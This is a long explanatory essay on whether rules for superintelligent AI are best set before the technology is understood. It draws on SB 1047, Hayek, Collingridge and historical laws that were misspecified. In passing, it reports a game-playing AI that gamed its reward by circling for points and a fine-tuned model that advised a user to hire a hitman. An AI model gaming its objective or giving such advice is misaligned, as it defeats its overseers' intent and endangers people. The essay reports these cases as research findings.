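# The Knowledge Problem Objection to Deciding the Governance of Superintelligence in Advance

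## What does the objection say, and which decisions is it aimed at?

The knowledge problem objection is an argument against settling the rules for superintelligent AI before anyone has built it. Its proponents argue that nobody yet understands what the rules would govern, so adopting them now would write present mistakes into law that might be hard or impossible to remove. The argument grew out of an older debate about when societies can control new technologies, and has come up repeatedly in disputes over AI legislation in the United States and Europe.

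A California bill from 2024 shows the sort of mistake the objection describes. SB 1047 would have placed safety duties on the developers of "covered models", and the version that passed the legislature covered a model only if it cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that the cutoff would have been more or less obsolete within months if the bill had become law. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, then among the best reasoning models in the world, and the final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. The comparison is a little unfair to the bill, since a final run leaves out the cost of earlier experiments, and the cutoff would still have covered the most expensive models. But the bill used training cost as a stand-in for danger, and cost almost immediately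 stopped being a reliable guide to it. The legislature would have had to pass a new bill to change the figure. An earlier draft had left the definition to a regulator, who could have updated it, but the dollar figure was probably added to reassure startups that the law would not apply to them.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, which a system might do without being superintelligent. An early rule is a rule, agreement or commitment adopted before the technology it governs exists, or before anyone understands it. A hasty rule is one made under time pressure, during or just after a crisis. Lock-in means that nobody can change an arrangement any longer, or can do so only with great difficulty. A misspecified rule, such as SB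 1047's cutoff, is worded in terms of a stand-in measure that fails to serve the rule's purpose.

### The premises

Laid out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. Nobody yet knows the facts on which good rules for superintelligence depend.
2. Anyone who writes rules now must assume something about those facts.
3. Some of the assumptions will turn out false.
4. Rules outlast the assumptions behind them.
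5. With advanced AI, they may outlast them by a very long time, perhaps permanently.

Premises 1 to 3 are about knowledge, premises 4 and 5 are about persistence, and the argument needs both. If a legislature could drop a mistaken rule within a week of noticing the mistake, early rules would be experiments with little risk, and ignorance would be a reason to try several. Persistence alone does no harm. People write constitutions because a rule that rests on true assumptions does more good the longer it lasts.

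The most useful illustration of the first premise comes from Dean Ball, a policy analyst and the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast on AI and other global problems, Ball discussed continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills after training. Engineers might achieve it by brute force, giving a model an enormous working memory for text, say 50 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Governing such a model would be much like governing today's models. Or they might find an algorithm that lets the model keep rewriting its own internal parameters, so that the system in use in March would differ from the one inspectors tested in January. That would bring different risks and require different rules. Ball did not know which method engineers would use, and he did not want lawmakers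 to bet on either.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) states the premise more bluntly: "We will not truly understand the impacts of advanced AI until we create it." Taken literally, this proves too much, because no rule could then be both informed and in time, and the objection would count against every kind of preparation. Ball's version is more modest, since a few more years may well answer the open questions on his list (how models will learn, whether AI companies will end up more like utilities or more like Standard Oil).

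The second premise holds more for some rules than for others, so the objection does not apply equally to every law that legislators might pass. A ceiling on training cost, for example, depends on many more assumptions about how dangerous systems come about than a duty to report serious incidents does. A good part of the disagreement is about how few assumptions a rule can depend on and still have an effect.

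The recent record gives the third premise some support. Leicht's *A Moving Target* traces the drafting of the EU's AI Act. The drafters first aimed at deployed systems, sorted by use. When the field moved to general-purpose models, they added a late provision with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Developers then began to get much of their improvement from computation spent while a model is answering, which a training threshold does not measure. A legislature can at least see technical errors like these. Robert Wiblin drew a worse possibility from his interview with Ball: lawmakers might pick the wrong problem, guarding against rogue AI when the real trouble is concentrated power, and give the job to bodies that AI interests then capture.

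Winter and Bullock argue that the errors would persist because regulatory regimes are stickier than people expect, which makes changing course slow and expensive. Ball writes that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices narrow later ones. He adds that once an office exists to oversee AI companies, other groups will want to use it. He expects teachers' unions, actors and therapists whose work AI threatens to try to use whatever powers the government already holds, and he cites laws in Nevada and Illinois that bar chatbots from providing mental health services as an early sign. On this account, support from such groups keeps a safety agency in place after its original purpose has gone.

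### How AI could make a rule last

That kind of stickiness lasts years or decades. The fifth premise claims far more, and the main argument for it comes from *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can.

Human institutions drift because humans staff them. Founders die, and their successors read the founding text in the light of their own interests. Even a loyal official can only guess what the founders would have wanted in a case they never imagined. An institution run by AI systems could avoid these problems. Computers can store a detailed statement of a goal, copy it exactly and correct any errors. The same system can fill every post for as long as the hardware is replaced, so there need be no successors with different ideas, and the institution can consult an unaltered copy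 of the original system when a new case comes up. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve nuanced specifications of many different values, and to build institutions that would probably pursue them competently for millions of years and plausibly for trillions.

This is a claim about feasibility, and it depends on two conditions. Someone must succeed in building AI that pursues the goal it was given, and the institution must be strong enough that no rival or revolt can overturn it. A training-cost cutoff in a state statute meets neither condition. The fifth premise therefore applies directly only to the narrow class of decisions that settle what goals powerful AI systems enforce or who commands them. For ordinary legislation, the objection must rely on the fourth premise instead, and the difficulty of amending a statute does not by itself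 show that the statute is permanent.

A law can still have lasting effects indirectly, however, and this is Ball's worry about open-source AI (models that anyone may download and run). If an early safety law makes it impractical to release such models, the law might be repealed in ten years, but by then a few companies could hold most of the capability and the power that goes with it. Repeal would not undo that. Ball allows that open source may turn out to be bad, in which case the same law would have done good, but he objects that nobody can tell yet.

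The possibility of permanent lock-in is also a reason against waiting, because lock-in can happen without an early rule. Even without any rules, whoever first controlled AI systems of the kind Finnveden and colleagues describe could entrench an arrangement of their own choosing.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, gave the older debate behind this objection its standard formulation in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Later they know, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Late control is hard partly because people and institutions have by then arranged their affairs around the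 technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the difficulty to constituencies that have grown up with an interest in keeping the technology going.

The knowledge objection is the first half of this dilemma. Its opponents mostly rely on the second half, which is that waiting brings more knowledge but leaves less control. Neither half refutes the other, and which one matters more in a given case depends on how fast knowledge grows compared with how fast control declines.

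The objection goes beyond Collingridge's formula by applying the same reasoning to the rules. Like a technology, a law comes to have groups that want to keep it, including the agency that administers it, the firms that have paid to comply and would like their competitors to pay too, and the firms it happens to exempt. Both the technology and the rule about it can therefore become entrenched, and acting early and waiting each guard against only one of these. As Genus and Stirling stress, Collingridge looked for ways to keep options open and decisions correctable. He did not conclude that governments should wait.

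### Which decisions are at issue

"Deciding in advance" covers at least four different acts, and the premises bear on them unequally.

The objection is usually aimed at statutes. A single legislature can amend a statute, but only by passing another bill, and anything written into the text, such as a dollar figure or a number of computing operations, stays there until it does. Legislators can reduce this problem by leaving definitions to an agency, though this somewhat reduces democratic control. They can also require less, as in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both now law, which mainly require the developers of the most capable models to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk.

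Treaties are harder to undo, because changing one generally requires the other parties' consent, and a state that withdraws loses their trust. A treaty prohibiting the development of the most advanced AI, which some campaigners want, would have to define "most advanced" in terms that inspectors could verify in several countries. Premises 2 and 4 apply especially strongly to such a treaty.

Bargains between rivals are a less familiar category. Two states or two companies might agree, before either has superintelligence, that whoever gets there first will share the power or the proceeds. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists agreements to share power among the measures that are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to compress decades of research progress into a few years. The first premise is not an objection to these bargains, because parties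 sign them precisely because they do not know who will win, and a party that finds itself ahead has much less reason to sign. The persistence premises still apply, since a bad division of power could last as long as a good one.

Company commitments are at the other extreme. Several developers have published frameworks that set out what they will do if a model shows dangerous abilities. A company can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, so lock-in is little concern, and critics usually complain that the commitments are too easy to change. But voluntary commitments can become binding. Winter and Bullock point out that the California and New York laws essentially require a kind of document that the companies were already producing voluntarily.

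### The main positions

Ball wants to wait for the problem to take shape, even though he puts the probability of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90%, according to Wiblin's summary of the 80,000 Hours interview. In the interview, he compared the change ahead to writing a new constitution. He thinks a policy imposed on many people demands much more confidence than a private bet. He would buy shares based on a view of the future that he held with 60 or 70% confidence, but he would not legislate on it. He also expects AGI to change how government works, so he is reluctant to extend ageing institutions to cover it now.

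Ball makes exceptions where the threat is well defined. He thinks governments were right to set new encryption standards before quantum computers arrived, because it is close to mathematically certain that those computers would break existing encryption. He sees biosecurity and cyberdefence as less clear-cut exceptions of the same kind. Ball opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 in 2025, largely because OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, had led him to believe that serious capabilities were near. He still thinks SB 53's compute threshold of 10^26 operations will become outdated. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses.

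OpenAI hired Ball in June 2026 to lead a new policy team, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*. His employer therefore has a stake in the answer, although he had made the argument well before he was hired. In *The Silent Consensus*, written in a personal capacity in November 2026, Ball (2026) predicted that governments would face one urgent discovery after another and that much AI policy would be made under that pressure. This prediction is in tension with advice to wait, because if he is right, a government that declines to write rules early may well end up writing them in haste.

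Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, goes further than Ball. He supports permissionless innovation, the principle that people should be free by default to develop and try new technologies, while government enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. He has long argued that policy built around hypothetical worst cases prevents the best cases from coming about. This argument depends only partly on regulators' lack of knowledge. It would favour leaving developers alone even if regulators knew a good deal more, because it rests on a general expectation that experiment does more good than harm. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attack a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in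 September, calling it a plan for comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing.

Winter and Bullock, of the legal research institute LawAI, accept much of what Ball says about ignorance. But they argue that governments should start building expertise and legal powers now, because these take years to develop, and leave the substantive rules for later. A 2026 RAND strategy for the United States, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, likewise recommends spending money now to preserve options because the path to superintelligence is so uncertain.

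Others want binding limits now. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark treated the missing knowledge as the reason for a ban, which he argued should hold until scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports building it.

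## What can rule-makers not know yet?

The objection's first premise is that nobody yet knows the facts on which good rules for superintelligence depend. There are at least five kinds of ignorance here. Lawmakers may not know how AI will develop. They may not know how companies, users and other governments will respond to a rule. Some knowledge exists but is spread across so many people that no central body could collect it. Some concepts are missing, such as an agreed way to count AI agents. And people are unsure what they ought to want from superintelligence. Waiting would reduce some of these kinds of ignorance much more than others, and the premise supports delay only where waiting would help.

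### How the technology will develop

Recent AI forecasts show how little people can foresee even a year or two ahead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. As part of a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had $100 billion by July.

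The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous mathematical questions, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

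Some forecasters made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent within three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace predicted in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They had expected a score of 85% on a leading test of software repair by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Todd found that the heads of AI companies had also been slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

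These errors support the first premise. Well-informed people were badly wrong over a year and a half, and a statute has to work for much longer than that. But most of the errors were underestimates of AI progress, which is a problem for anyone who wants to wait. Suppose a government had relied on Todd's forecast, which was bolder than most, and scheduled a review of its AI laws for 2030, when models were expected to have nearly mastered FrontierMath. The review would have come more than three years late. If people usually underestimate how fast AI progresses, governments have less time to learn than they think.

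The forecasters did better on the general direction of progress than on dates and scores. In early 2025, Todd predicted that four sources of improvement, including training on more data and letting models reason for longer, would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. A rule that depends only on the general direction is therefore more likely to fit the facts than one that depends on a specific date or score. But neither forecasting record helps much with Ball's question about continual learning, which is about what kind of system engineers will build.

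Time will answer that question, but many others can't be answered until someone builds the system. Hadfield (2026) writes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that there is no scientific understanding of why today's models work or of what abilities may emerge as they grow. In one experiment, researchers further trained a publicly available model on examples of insecure computer code. The model then wrote insecure code, as one might expect, but it also advised users who were unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman. Winter and Bullock add that a system may have abilities that even its makers don't know about at first.

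Ball expects many of the open questions to be settled within a few years, which assumes that researchers' understanding will at least keep up with AI systems. But new abilities may arrive faster than researchers can explain the old ones, and officials in 2030 could then understand their AI systems less well than today's officials understand current models. The problem would be worst with superintelligence, which might be better than its testers even at designing the tests.

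One hopeful reply is that AI will do much of the studying. *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on research priorities in AI strategy, guesses that humanity's capacity for such research could be a hundred times greater in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. On this view, people should put off most detailed work on, say, legal regimes for living alongside superintelligent agents, because researchers with AI help will do it far better later. This works only if AI can help with the research before it gains the abilities that call for rules, and the essay concedes that nobody knows in what order AI's abilities will come. It also warns that early systems could bury researchers in "convincing-seeming slop", and the extra analysis would help a legislature only if somebody could tell which of it was sound.

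### How people will respond to a rule

Even someone who could forecast the technology perfectly would have to guess how people would respond to a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* illustrates this with Adam Smith's "man of system", who thinks he can arrange the members of a society like chess pieces, and forgets that they move by themselves. Rule-makers may be able to predict some responses, but they can't dictate them, just as a farmer can't decide whether insects evolve resistance to a pesticide.

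*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI companies might have considerable leeway to manipulate what they disclose, much as banks tend to game their regulators' stress tests. If rule-makers required reports and assumed they would be honest, officials could become more confident without being better informed. The reactions of foreign governments are even harder to predict. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in liberal democracies would make a catastrophe less likely in the long run, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. Treaty campaigners expect that those states could be persuaded to sign. Both views are guesses about how governments would react to a rule that none of them has yet faced.

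Waiting does little to reduce this kind of ignorance, because officials learn about evasion mainly from rules already in force. They can learn something from related fields, as the comparison with banks shows. But a legislature that waited until 2030 to act would know much more about AI and hardly any more about how developers would respond to its statute.

### Hayek on scattered knowledge

The phrase "knowledge problem" goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, whom critics of early AI legislation often cite. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the local, fast-changing information that finely tuned rules require. They have to guess how fast and in what direction a technology will develop, and they end up settling questions in law while those questions are still changing.

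Hayek's own argument, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), was against central economic planning. He wrote that no one ever has all the facts about resources, techniques and people's preferences, because they exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces of knowledge held by separate people. He granted that if one mind did have them all, working out the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic.

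Some of this knowledge is scientific, and a well-chosen body of experts might assemble it. Much of it is what Hayek called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle. Statistics cannot convey such knowledge to a planning office, because statisticians must group things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. The knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Hayek concluded that planners should leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

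The man on the spot also needs to know something about the wider economy, which Hayek argued he can learn from prices. When tin becomes scarce, the higher price gives its users enough reason to use less, so they don't have to find out whether a mine has closed or someone has discovered a new use for the metal.

Hayek's Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), added an argument about prediction. Societies and markets have what he called organised complexity, meaning that the outcome depends on how particular parts connect. Predicting a specific event would therefore require facts about every part, whereas in some other systems with many parts, averages are enough. He compared this to a ball game between players of about equal skill. An observer who knew the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can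 know all that. A spectator who knows the rules can still say what sorts of moves to expect. Hayek called such forecasts "pattern predictions" and insisted that they were real predictions, which events could prove false.

Hayek also warned in the lecture that people who want to look scientific tend to treat what they can measure as what matters. The warning fits AI law closely, since the California legislators who drafted SB 1047 could measure the cost of training a model but not how dangerous the model was.

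### Does the argument favour waiting?

Hayek's description fits the uses of AI well, because the nurses on a ward or the teachers in a school know things about how a system works there that no ministry could write down. It fits the most advanced models less well because, as Hadfield points out, much of what anyone knows about them is held by a few companies and protected by trade secrets and confidentiality agreements. This knowledge is more hidden than scattered, and a government can order the companies to disclose it. In 2023 Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a national registry to which developers would report, in confidence, a model's size, its training data, the tests they had run and what they knew of its abilities and risks. Nobody understands some things, such as why the model trained on insecure code recommended murder, and a market cannot pool knowledge that no participant has.

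A bigger difficulty for the objection is that scattered knowledge stays scattered over time. A central board in 2040 would be as ignorant of local circumstances as a board in 2026, so Hayek's argument counts against late central decisions as much as early ones. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) separates his diagnosis, that socially relevant knowledge is dispersed and often changes too quickly to centralise, from his claim about which institutions suit such knowledge. Neither is about timing. A person who accepts both has a reason to leave more decisions to people close to the facts, whenever those decisions are made.

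*Regulatory Markets* (2023) recommends that private businesses compete to develop and sell methods of regulating AI, so that people who work closely with the technology have a reason to pass on what they know. Dickinson prefers the courts, which develop the law gradually through particular cases. A legislature could set up a regulatory market before superintelligence arrives, and the courts are already deciding cases.

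Powerful AI might even weaken Hayek's diagnosis. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model a business with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a small chain of cafés, and ask who should own the premises. Ownership matters because people put more effort into what they control. If a manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood cannot be recorded, headquarters cannot use it without her, and the business does better when she owns the café. If AI can record and copy that knowledge, who should own the café depends on two quantities. The first, λ, is the factor by which directing both cafés jointly multiplies the return on a manager's effort. The second, α, is the share of the return that she could earn without headquarters.

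The model divides profits according to what each party adds to every possible partnership. Take the return on her effort when she and headquarters run one café as the unit. The part of her incentive that changes with ownership is then λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it is the owner, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall. If a manager could earn a fifth of the return alone, joint direction would have to raise the return by more than 60%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is pushing businesses this way. They cite Walmart, where machine learning on sales data can now reveal things about customers that once only a local shopkeeper would have known.

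According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no computer could solve Hayek's problem, because the information doesn't exist until buyers and sellers create it by making and refusing offers. That may well be true of prices, but it is less convincing for safety. Testers might establish, without any trade taking place, whether a model can help someone build a weapon. If AI does make such facts easier to collect, a central regulator would gain from waiting, but only because Hayek's diagnosis no longer held. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that centralised economic power can bring centralised political power, so the later, better-informed rule might come from an authority that was much harder to resist.

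### Rules that need little foresight

In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) distinguished general rules of conduct, which governments can set in advance, from orders aimed at particular results. He compared the first to writing the Highway Code and the second to telling people where to drive. Someone drafting a rule of the road does not need to know who will be driving or why. But the number of pigs farmers should raise depends on the circumstances of the moment, so an authority cannot settle it for long periods ahead.

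Hayek saw legislators' ignorance of a general rule's particular effects as a merit, because they can be impartial when they cannot tell whom the rule will help. He wanted such rules to last so that people could plan around them. This almost reverses the objection's fourth premise, that rules outlast the assumptions behind them, because a general rule depends on few assumptions and does more good the longer it lasts. He also accepted that building regulations and factory laws, wise or not, could be consistent with his principles if they were meant to be permanent and did not single out particular people.

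A law that makes whoever deploys an AI system pay for the damage it does resembles the Highway Code, while a law that fixes how much computing power each company may use in 2030 is closer to the pig quota. Dickinson believes that the rules on negligence, contract and fraud already provide most of the general law AI requires, and that changes to that law should be rare and modest.

That is a good reason to start with general rules, but they do not cover everything. Hayek admitted that his distinction blurs when a law has obvious short-term effects on known people, and a law on the most capable models would bind a few companies whose names everyone knows. Courts also can't refine the law until a harm gives them something to rule on, and there would be no later case if that harm were a catastrophe from which nobody recovered. Winter and Bullock compare AI with nuclear technology. Many people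 now think that governments regulated nuclear power too heavily, but almost nobody would leave the private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market. General rules work best where mistakes are small and frequent, but the people most worried about superintelligence expect mistakes to be large and rare.

### Missing concepts

A rule of the road applies to any driver, and so far it has been easy to say what counts as one driver. It is harder if copies of a single AI system are driving 10,000 cars. *Which questions can't we punt?* lists several similar puzzles among its research topics: which AI systems count as entities and which as tools, and how to think about systems made up of other systems, or of people and AI working together. Hadfield notes that autonomous AI agents are not yet subjects of the law.

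Much of ordinary law depends on being able to count the people or things it governs. A limit on what each AI agent may spend achieves little if the operator can start a thousand more agents. A licence for a model is hard to interpret if the model keeps learning after the inspection, as in Ball's example. If AI systems ever gained political rights, "one person, one vote" would be unworkable until someone decided whether two identical copies were two persons.

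Experience with real systems should help here, but someone still has to work out the missing concepts. The essay suggests that AI may learn to do strategic research with existing concepts before it can devise good new ones, in which case human work on concepts would stay useful for longer than most other preparation. Some questions, such as how beings of vastly different abilities could live together on healthy terms, may take so many years of thought that people would have to begin now. This lack of concepts is therefore a reason to start thinking early, even where it is also a reason not to legislate yet.

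Governments have sometimes got round the problem by inventing the unit they needed. Hadfield recounts that the Qin dynasty in China began imposing legal surnames in the fourth century BCE, and that European states did something similar much later, partly to collect taxes. Cars now carry identification numbers for comparable reasons. Hadfield proposes registering and identifying AI agents as well. Officials who set up such a register would choose, rather than discover, what counts as one agent. Developers would then design their products around that definition, so a poor choice could become entrenched in the way Collingridge described.

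### What is worth wanting

Lawmakers who had all the relevant facts and concepts would still need to know what to aim for. Hayek argued in 1944 that detailed planning would require a complete system of values, ranking better pay for nurses against more services for the sick, and milk for children against the wages of farm workers. No society has such a system. Superintelligence raises questions that people have even less basis for answering, such as whether the interests of AI systems count and how much, how people should divide the resources of space, and how much work humans should keep for themselves if machines do it better.

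Evidence can only partly settle some disagreements that look factual. Winter and Bullock say there is no scientifically certain way to tell whether the possible benefits of transformative AI outweigh the risks. Better evidence could narrow the estimates of both, but it could not determine how much weight to give a small chance of losing everything against a large chance of being much better off.

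Uncertainty about values is the kind of ignorance most likely to be permanent. People may change their minds after living with advanced AI for a while, and time to argue is worth having, but a government that waited for everyone to agree about values before making rules would never make any. General rules let people who want different things live under the same law, because the rules don't specify which ends to pursue. The decisions that Finnveden and colleagues describe, in which someone gives AI systems a detailed set of values to enforce indefinitely, would fix those ends. Uncertainty about values is a strong reason not to make such a decision early, and it would be almost as strong a reason a century from now.

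## How have rules written ahead of a technology fared?

Two of the objection's premises are that some of the assumptions behind an early rule will turn out false and that the rule will stay in force anyway. Governments have written rules ahead of a technology often enough for people to check both.

Winter and Bullock think governments have been terrible at predicting where a technology will go, and that rules aimed at poorly understood risks often turn out to be useless or harmful. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from their institute, LawAI, gives the full account, whose central idea comes from AI safety research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to win races, but they rewarded it for scoring points because points were easier to build into the training. The system never finished the course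 because it could score more by driving in tight circles and collecting the same bonuses over and over, even while crashing into other boats and occasionally catching fire.

Lawmakers, too, often can't put what they want into words that a court could apply, so they write the rule about something easier to recognise. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule is over-inclusive if its purpose is to spare visitors from diesel fumes, because it also keeps out vehicles that produce none, and under-inclusive if its purpose is to keep out loud music, because anyone can carry in a speaker.

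Some mismatch between a rule and its purpose is worth accepting. Frederick Schauer, another legal philosopher, compared a speed limit of 55 miles per hour with an instruction to drive safely. Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 40, but drivers and police can apply the number without arguing about it. A rule becomes misspecified when its stand-in, such as the speed in this example, no longer serves the purpose, and a new technology can cause this in two ways. Legislators who confidently predict a particular device tend to write a rule that covers too little, because the device may never catch on, while those with only a vague idea of the danger tend to use broad words that cover too much.

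The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 banned the distribution of any technology, product, service or device designed mainly to decrypt copyrighted works. Howard Coble, one of the congressmen behind it, said that the drafters were aiming at "black boxes", like the descramblers people used to steal cable television. Those boxes never appeared, and pirates shared free software instead. Courts applied the ban to computer code and even to links to websites that hosted it, which raised free-speech problems that nobody in Congress had expected. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* counts this as a failure. But the broad wording also let the ban reach the tools that pirates actually used, which a law against boxes alone would have missed.

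### The Audio Home Recording Act

Congress had passed a law of the narrower kind six years earlier. Analogue tape loses sound quality with each generation of copies, but digital copies lose almost none, so one purchased recording can become thousands of near-perfect ones. By the late 1980s manufacturers had digital audio tape recorders that could make such copies, but the threat of lawsuits from record companies kept them from selling the machines widely in the United States.

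The two industries eventually struck a bargain, which Congress enacted in October 1992 as the Audio Home Recording Act. The record companies gave up the right to sue people for taping music at home. In return, every "digital audio recording device" had to include a system that blocked copies of copies, and manufacturers had to pay a royalty of 2% on the devices and 3% on blank tapes and discs. Congress assumed that digital tape recorders would soon be in most homes.

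The Act counted a machine as a recording device only if it could copy a "digital musical recording", which meant an object holding only sounds and material incidental to them. The definition expressly excluded any object that also held computer programs, so a compact disc qualified but a computer's hard drive did not.

In September 1998, just under six years after the Act became law, Diamond Multimedia introduced the Rio, a portable music player that copied MP3 files from its owner's computer. It had no copy-blocking system and Diamond paid no royalties, so the record companies sued. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (O'Scannlain, 1999), the federal appeals court held that the Rio was not a digital audio recording device because it copied music from a hard drive, which was not a digital musical recording. The trial judge had warned that this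 reading would "effectively eviscerate" the Act, since any manufacturer could escape it by passing the music through a computer. O'Scannlain replied that this might be true, but that Congress seemed to have created the loophole on purpose.

Digital tape never became popular with American consumers, and the Act's royalties peaked at $5.2 million in 2000. At the time of the lawsuit, the record companies claimed they were losing $300 million a year to ordinary piracy alone.

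The judgment shows that Congress had considered personal computers. The Senate's report on the bill explained that the Act would not cover them, because people bought them mainly to run programs and store data. The senators did not foresee a combination of developments. In 1992 the music on one compact disc would have filled hundreds of floppy discs. MP3 compression then made music files about twelve times smaller, and faster internet connections made it practical to send them. Congress would not have learned this by studying tape recorders more in 1992, but it would have by waiting a few years, so the case gives the knowledge objection real support.

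O'Scannlain also disagreed with the music industry about what the Act was for. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* emphasises the goal of stopping copies of copies, and by that standard the Act failed completely. O'Scannlain thought the Act's main purpose was to protect people's right to copy music for private use, and he found the Rio entirely consistent with that. When a law is a bargain between two industries, it may be impossible to say whose purpose its wording was supposed to serve.

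The Act is still law, as the objection's fourth premise would predict. But its mistake did not hold back the new technology, because MP3 players fell outside it. The record companies bore most of the cost, because they had given up lawsuits in exchange for royalties and received very little. A safety law that was too narrow could do more damage than this one did if governments relied on it and took no other precautions.

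### Nuclear weapons "in orbit"

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, which took effect in October 1967, bans states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. Less than a month later, Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, announced that the Soviet Union was probably testing a weapon that would complete only part of an orbit.

An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and falls back. McNamara (1967) explained in *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* that the new vehicle would enter an orbit about 100 miles up, and a rocket engine would then slow it so that it dropped out, usually before completing a circuit. At that height it could evade some early-warning radars. Defenders could not tell where it would land until the engine fired, roughly three minutes before impact. When a reporter asked about the treaty, McNamara answered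 that the Soviets had agreed not to put warheads in "full orbit", and that this orbit was only fractional.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* presents the case as a loophole in the words "in orbit", on the view that an object is not in orbit until it has circled the Earth once. Officials at the time did not read the words that way. Edward Welsh, executive secretary of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, wrote to the White House the next day that Article IV does not mention a full orbit, and argued that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to complete one. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff thought the tests were lawful for another reason. Nobody had evidence that the vehicles carried nuclear warheads, and the treaty does not ban testing a rocket that could carry one. Keeny also believed the drafters had meant to stop states from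 keeping bombs overhead in peacetime as a threat, which a weapon launched only in war would not do.

According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit*, State Department officials rejected McNamara's reading too, but the administration overruled them because it cared far more about getting Soviet cooperation on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The loophole was therefore partly a political choice about how to read the text.

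The weapon was not a surprise either. McNamara said the United States had considered building one some years earlier but decided against it, because it would be less accurate than an ordinary missile and carry a smaller warhead. He also said engineers had been developing a new radar against such weapons for years. The drafters could have named partial orbits in the 1967 ban if both sides had wanted to. Inspectors would still have struggled to enforce it. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned in 1966 that the country had no way to verify whether a satellite carried a nuclear weapon.

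The Soviet Union later deployed 18 of the missiles. The United States extended its warning systems, and in 1979 the two governments agreed to ban partial-orbit missiles explicitly, in an arms treaty that the US Senate never ratified. The original rule clearly had a gap that took a long time to close, but this is weak evidence that its drafters knew too little about the technology.

### A law about a familiar technology

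The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act serves as a comparison because most of what it covers was already familiar. In *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, Ohm calls it the most important federal law against hacking. Congress first passed it in 1984 and rewrote the key passage in 1996. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding one's authorised access.

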